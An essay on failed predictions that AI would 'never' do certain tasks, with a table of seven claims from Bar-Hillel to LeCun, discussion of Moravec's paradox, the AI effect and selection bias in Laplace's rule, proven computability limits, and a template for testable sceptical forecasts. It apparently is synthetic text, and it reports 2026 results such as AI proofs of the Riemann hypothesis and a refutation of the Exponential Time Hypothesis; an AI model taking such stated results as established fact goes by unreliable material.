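Not every sceptic has such a record. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the forecasts of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* sums up the result as one wrong prediction after another. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% the next year.

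The next test of Brooks's forecasts is humanoid robots. The head of one manufacturer has said they will be in 10% of American households by 2030. Brooks predicts that the hands of any robot in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

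## Why the claims fail, and what the pattern can and cannot predict

Brooks's forecast about robot hands may well hold, but many other predictions about what machines won't do have failed. The table lists seven that people usually count as failures, with the number of years from each claim to the first clear success by a machine.

| Who and when | Claim | Kind of claim | Argument | Years until refuted | Premise that failed |
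|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No imaginable program will choose the right meaning of "pen" | Never at all | It would need an encyclopedia that nobody can supply | 66 at most | Somebody has to write the knowledge down |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers will make little progress at chess | Never by a given method | Players notice what matters, but programs can only search | 2 (Mac Hack) or 32 (Deep Blue) | Search can't make up for noticing |
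| Hofstadter, 1979 | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Never without a given ability | Playing that well takes general intelligence | 18 | A machine has to play as people do |
| Hut, 1997 | Go may take a hundred years | Not for N years | Programs were weak and the search was enormous | 19 | Nobody would soon find a way to score positions |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Rules for a left turn across traffic are hard to imagine | Never by a given method | The driver has too much to see and judge | About 20 | Somebody has to write the rules |
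| Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012 | No program will beat guessing on Winograd schemas without working out what is going on | Never without a given ability | Word statistics can't supply the background knowledge | 7 | There is no other way to get the answers |
| LeCun, 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that objects move with the table under them | Never by a given method | No text explains it | 1 | Text has to state a fact in order to teach it |

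The table is a little unfair to the sceptics. Hut said only "may be", and Levy and Murnane wrote "at present", so strictly only five of the seven claims failed. GPT-4, whose answer refuted LeCun's example, may have learned from images as well as text. Bar-Hillel's 66 years is an upper limit, because hardly anyone has published a test of his sentence.

There are several popular explanations for such failures, and none of them fits all seven cases.

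### Assuming that machines must work as people do

Dreyfus, Hofstadter and the designers of the Winograd schema challenge based their claims on a fair description of how people do the task, but wrongly assumed that a machine could not succeed any other way. Good chess players notice things before they calculate, and readers use common sense to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

This explanation doesn't fit Bar-Hillel, because a machine needs some knowledge of sizes to choose the right meaning of "pen", just as a person does. It doesn't fit Hut either. David Fotland, who reasoned the same way about Go, was largely right that brute-force search would fail. The way people do a task is good evidence that their method works, but it doesn't rule out others.

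Premises of this kind often go unstated. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recommends looking for them before arguing about the conclusion. One of its examples is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem makes AI impossible. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true sentence that it can't prove. Lucas thought that people can see that the sentence is true.

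Armstrong and his co-authors found that Lucas's argument has a hidden assumption that a real program on a real computer resembles a formal system that already knows everything it could ever prove. A program might instead resemble a person, who proves a few things slowly and sometimes contradicts himself. Lucas could still be right, but he would have to defend that assumption without help from Gödel's theorem.

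### From "no known method" to "no method"

Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for a machine that could make everyday inferences, and concluded that no imaginable program could do it. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine discovering the rules a driver uses to turn left. When Hut predicted a wait of a century, he also assumed that a missing method would stay missing. This explanation fits all three well but fits LeCun badly, because he thought he knew how machines would learn about tables, namely by watching video.

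In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, describes how a new method can appear. One of his examples is the problem of how many colours are needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to five, using a network of 1,581 points that nobody can paint correctly with four colours.

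OpenAI's model raised the limit to six by proving that if any five-colour painting worked, then one with certain tidy mathematical properties would work too, and that no such painting exists. Mathematicians had studied tidy paintings before, but nobody had used them to settle the question for all paintings. When Gasarch heard the result in October 2026, he assumed the model had searched for a bigger network, a method that had reached its limit.

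Fortnow's prediction that he won't live to see a proof that P ≠ NP also rests on the lack of a method. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, he explains that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network with every setting of its weights. He compares using language models for this to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

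A reader called Patrick replied under the post that somebody a few centuries ago could have made the same argument about the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and a proof has to rule out every other arrangement in space. Mathematicians proved it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed the problem. The comparison is evidence against "never" but not against "not in my lifetime", since the proof took nearly four centuries. Patrick's other argument does address "not in my lifetime": AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or even days. The results of 2026 make this plausible for many problems. Whether it holds for P versus NP depends on how many of the missing ideas have to come one after another.

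### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that natural selection refined seeing and moving over many millions of years, so people do them without noticing how much work is involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, so it is slow and feels hard. If that is right, how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that can do it.

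The paradox explains some optimists' errors well. Car executives promised self-driving cars too soon because driving feels easy. The paradox also fits the fact that by the end of 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis while robots still struggled with a cluttered house.

It explains the seven failures less well. Bar-Hillel, Levesque and his co-authors, and Levy and Murnane knew that a task can be easy for people and hard for computers, and chose their examples for that reason. They went wrong by expecting the gap to last. Only the claims about chess and Go treated something hard for people as hard for machines. The order of events doesn't fit the simple version either. Winograd schemas take people no effort and Millennium Prize problems defeat nearly everyone, yet programs solved the schemas seven years earlier.

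Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox empirically. He thinks it reflects what AI researchers consider worth working on and can't predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people, and 25 are easy only for machines. Knowing how hard a task is for people then tells you nothing about how hard it is for machines. But researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both and avoid those that look hopeless for both. The paradox holds for all 50 tasks that remain.

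Epoch AI defends a narrower version. A skill should be especially hard to reproduce if it is very old and being better at it greatly helped an animal survive and breed, because evolution will then have improved it for a long time. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old too, but there was little advantage in being good at it while everyone else was bad at it. On this version, language should be easier for machines than housework, and so far it has been. The narrow version therefore has some predictive power, and Narayanan's verdict on it is too harsh, though he seems right about the slogan.

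### Treating current systems as the limit

In 1972 Dreyfus thought Mac Hack had reached "a point of saturation". Fifty years later Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and that AI was a long way from taking one of his papers, filling in the details of the proofs and checking them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he quotes this passage and admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

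People also assume that progress won't get faster than it is now. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that if the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, the set must contain evenly spaced runs of every length, such as the run of three 5, 11, 17. In 2020 two mathematicians proved the first case, runs of three. Gasarch thought that people might go on to prove it for runs of four, and that anything longer was out of reach. OpenAI's model proved it for all lengths at once.

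But LeCun and Bar-Hillel were both wrong about the future without assuming that it would look like the present. LeCun said that even "GPT 5000" would never learn about the table, so he was explicitly thinking of far better models. Bar-Hillel likewise meant every imaginable program.

Assuming little change is also a decent rule when progress is slow. It beat most of the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, and it would have done well on household robots since 2018. But it fails once progress comes, and its past successes don't help predict when that will happen.

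### Using a narrow task as a proxy

Hofstadter used chess as a proxy for general intelligence, and Levesque and his co-authors used interpreting pronouns as a proxy for common sense. In both cases a program succeeded at the task without having the broader ability. This explanation doesn't apply to Hut's claim about Go or Levy and Murnane's claim about driving, because neither used the task as a proxy.

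A task is most tempting as a proxy for a broader ability when the two seem to go together. Kocijan and colleagues recall that the developers of the Winograd schema challenge didn't think the schemas covered everything an intelligent person knows, but believed that a system able to reason with the knowledge they did cover would know even more and have a way to acquire the rest. This is a sensible belief about people, since a child who understands why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase will understand many other things about objects. RoBERTa's ability to solve the schemas didn't come with the same broader knowledge.

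The quality of the proxy was also hard to check, although a program's answers were easy to mark. Kocijan and colleagues write that the line between matching words that go together and using common sense is often unclear. Knowing that pills can't be pregnant, for example, might be either. The developers also couldn't say precisely which body of text to use when deciding whether two words occur together too often.

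### The AI effect

Once a program can do a task, people often decide that the task never needed intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this habit, now called the AI effect, in her book *Machines Who Think*. Brooks, now better known as a sceptic, complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as just computation once they understand how it works. Hofstadter's change of mind about chess in 1996 and Kasparov's comparison of Deep Blue to an alarm clock both look like examples.

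The usual reply is that the solved task was a poor test of intelligence, and sometimes this is plainly true. In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and its ignorance, and it fooled a third of the judges. Kocijan and colleagues call such winners "clearly non-intelligent", and few people would disagree. People who refused to call Goostman intelligent had good reason to, and were not doing it to protect human pride.

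However, critics can give this reply after every success, so we need a way to tell when it is fair. One test is whether anyone made the point beforehand. Hofstadter warned in 2011 that clever engineers would solve Winograd schemas without any progress on understanding, and ARC Prize said when it launched its games that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Another test is whether the critic can name something the system can't do but should be able to do if it had the ability the task was supposed to require. Critics could easily do this for Deep Blue, which couldn't explain checkmate, and for RoBERTa, which could only choose between nouns.

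LeCun does less well on the first test. After GPT-4 solved his table example, he objected that language models retrieve their answers without thinking. That may be true, but it is a new claim and doesn't make the old one right. He does better on the second test, because he can point to robots that can't clear the table.

Enthusiasts also change their standards. Companies now sell electric helicopters without wheels as flying cars. Enthusiasts promised cars that would drive themselves anywhere, then settled for taxis that operate in mapped areas with remote staff on call.

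### Seven failures in seven cases

The table seems to support a simple induction, that claims of this kind have always failed and so the next one will too. Armstrong and his co-authors call this sort of reasoning the outside view, which means grouping cases, finding a trend, and extending it to a new case. They cite evidence that it improves predictions in some fields, but note that people rarely justify the grouping.

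Any estimate of whether a new claim of impossibility will fail depends heavily on which past claims it is grouped with. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer's remark about the 247, an airliner that held ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built." They also point out that the law of conservation of energy predicts that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. The two claims have the same form, but bigger planes were soon built, while every inventor who tried to make a perpetual motion machine has failed. Grouping a new claim under "people said it was impossible" puts it with both the claim that failed and the one that has held.

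Suppose we accept the grouping anyway. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much to expect from a run of similar results. Let $\theta$ be the unknown share of such claims that fail, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After seven failures in seven cases, the probability that the next claim fails is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta\cdot\theta^7\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^7\,d\theta}=\frac{1/9}{1/8}=\frac{8}{9}.$$

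The rule gives $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ failures in $n$ cases. Five failures in seven cases, the strict reading of the table, would give 6/9, or two-thirds.

Neither figure means anything, because the seven cases are in the table *because* people count them as failures. The factor $\theta^7$ is the probability of seven failures among seven claims drawn at random. If somebody goes looking for failures, a list of seven will contain seven failures whether the true share is 10% or 90%. The factor is then 1 for every $\theta$ above zero, and the calculation becomes

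$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 1\,d\theta}=\frac{1}{2},$$

which is the value Laplace's rule gives before any evidence at all.

The October 2026 results in mathematics show the size of the effect, because the full list of problems is known. Someone who saw only the 372 problems on which OpenAI published results would estimate the chance of solving the next one at 373/374, or 99.7%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the better estimate is 373/4,002, or about 9%. Even that estimate depends on who chose the problems. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

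Thousands of people must have said that AI would never do something, but nobody has a full list of these claims or keeps a record of the ones that still stand. Armstrong and Sotala searched the literature systematically rather than relying on a few famous quotations, but most of their analysis concerns dates for human-level AI.

A full list wouldn't completely solve the problem, because a "never" claim has no deadline. However long AI goes without writing a great novel, it could still write one later, so events can only disprove the claim that it never will. Apart from claims with a proof, every "never" claim that events have settled must therefore have failed. This would be true even if AI had hardly improved since 1960.

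The same problem distorts the years in the table, which fall from 66 to 1. A claim from 2022 can only appear in a table made in 2026 if it failed within four years, so one that will take forty years to fail is missing. AI has sped up, and there is good evidence for that elsewhere, but the drop in this column isn't reliable evidence of it.

The failures are better evidence about arguments than about conclusions. The premise that somebody would have to write the knowledge down failed in translation and driving, and it also misled Go programmers, so it should carry little weight in future claims. A failed claim may still come with useful analysis. Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus, though an outsider, was very prescient about the AI of his time. But they call the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, wildly inaccurate, although it would have seemed the most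 reliable estimate available then.

Bad reasons can also lead to true conclusions. Chollet argued from the weakness of existing language models that making them bigger would not solve his puzzles, and his conclusion was probably right. Finding one of the five mistakes in an argument is therefore a reason to ignore the argument, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

### Limits with a proof

A few impossibility claims have been proved, so they will hold for any future machine. The best known concerns the halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

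Programmers do use checkers that handle many programs and return "don't know" for the rest. The proof also doesn't apply if there is a time limit, since you can find out whether a program stops within a billion steps by running it for that many. Finally, the proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program running on it without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, but there are far too many states for anyone to settle the question by waiting.

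Another proven limit, known since 1970, is that no algorithm can determine, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. It is still possible to solve particular equations, such as $y^2=x^3-2$, which has the solution $x=3$, $y=5$. In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm, and therefore no AI, can determine in every case whether such an equation has a solution in fractions either.

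People can also think a theorem rules out much more than it does. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds's argument, based on the "No Free Lunch" results, that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This still allows a program that does better than every human in every situation a human will ever encounter, though it may seem at first to rule out AI altogether.

Some theorems rule out a method instead of a result. Computer scientists call these barrier results, and Gasarch gives an example in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Suppose every program can consult an "oracle", a black box that instantly answers questions of a certain kind. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so an argument that would work equally well with any oracle can't settle whether P equals NP. A barrier result proves a claim of the form "never by a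 given method", and Dreyfus and LeCun had no comparable proof for theirs.

### Limits that rest on a conjecture

Most supposed limits in computer science depend on unproved assumptions, and one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem with $n$ variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". The question is whether some assignment satisfies every condition. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that every algorithm needs about $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. This would mean that a better algorithm might reduce the exponent, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with $n$.

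The hypothesis covered every possible algorithm, so it was also a claim about what AI would never do. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in a group of such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. He named a stronger form of the hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, an assumption about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Ten years later, AI disproved the first and proved the second in the same month. Fortnow was right about the near future, but nobody could have told from the experts' confidence which assumption was true.

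OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October 2026. As Fortnow describes it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps whose main factor is

$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

As $n$ grows, the fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a different refutation, which an internal Claude model found.

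The fraction shrinks very slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant hidden in the $O$, then with 65,536 variables, $\log n$ is 16 and the fraction is 4/4 = 1, so nothing is saved. With $2^{100}$ variables, it is still 0.66. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated from the details of the algorithm that the version with the best bound is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such an input.

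The hypothesis has therefore failed as a statement about growth, but large, awkward 3-SAT problems are still very hard in practice for now. Many other hardness results assumed the hypothesis. For example, it implied that checking every possible group is essentially the best way to find $k$ people in a network who all know each other. That result has lost its support, but Fortnow points out that it may still be true. The new algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

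A week after that post, Fortnow made a new impossibility claim, that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs use. Given Szeider's figure, this is about as safe as a prediction can be for the existing versions, but for versions nobody has written yet, this claim is also unproven.

In the same post, Fortnow wrote that P versus NP needs new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own". Barrier results show that some familiar techniques can't work, which supports the claim that new ones are needed. The claim that AI won't find them on its own is a guess, and the model's new approach to painting the plane is some evidence against it.

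### How to write a sceptical forecast

A sceptic can make a "never" claim testable by turning it into a forecast with five parts. LeCun's example of clearing the dinner table could become the following forecast, with illustrative figures.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | A robot clears a dinner table set for four and loads the dishwasher. |
| Conditions | It succeeds in 18 of 20 homes that it has never seen, in under 30 minutes each, with no remote operator and nothing broken. |
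| Date | Before 1 January 2032 |
| Probability | 70% that no robot will have done it |
| What success would show | Robots can handle ordinary household objects in unfamiliar kitchens. It would not show that they can look after a frail person. |

The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 if no robot has done it by 2032 and 0.49 if one has. A more confident sceptic should say 95%, which would score 0.0025 or 0.90 respectively.

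A forecast that gives only one date often leaves out part of what the forecaster believes. Gasarch has made three predictions about when somebody would prove the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. At the start of 2026 he expected one by 2046, and AI produced it that year. Gasarch marks the last forecast as literally right but really wrong, because he had been thinking of ten to twenty years. Separate probabilities for 2027, 2036 and 2046 would have recorded that belief, and the one for 2027 would have scored badly.

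The conditions require a way to judge results without relying on taste. Epoch AI's list of unsolved mathematical problems meets this requirement because each problem comes with a program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes earlier successes as an existence proof that AI can make important contributions to mathematics. The list is meant to answer further questions, such as the significance of the problems AI can solve, and mathematicians have sorted its problems into tiers on that basis.

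Even a careful rule may need revision. On 16 September 2026 Epoch AI changed how it treats problems that a person and an AI solve together. It announced the date of the change, so readers can tell which rule applied to each result. A forecaster can also make dated revisions, as long as the old version stays visible and is still scored.

Fortnow's claim that AI won't find the techniques for P versus NP "on its own" can't be scored without this kind of rule. If a mathematician suggests a promising approach and a model writes the proof, the claim could count as right or wrong. Fortnow would have to say in advance which it would be, and who decides whether the technique was new.
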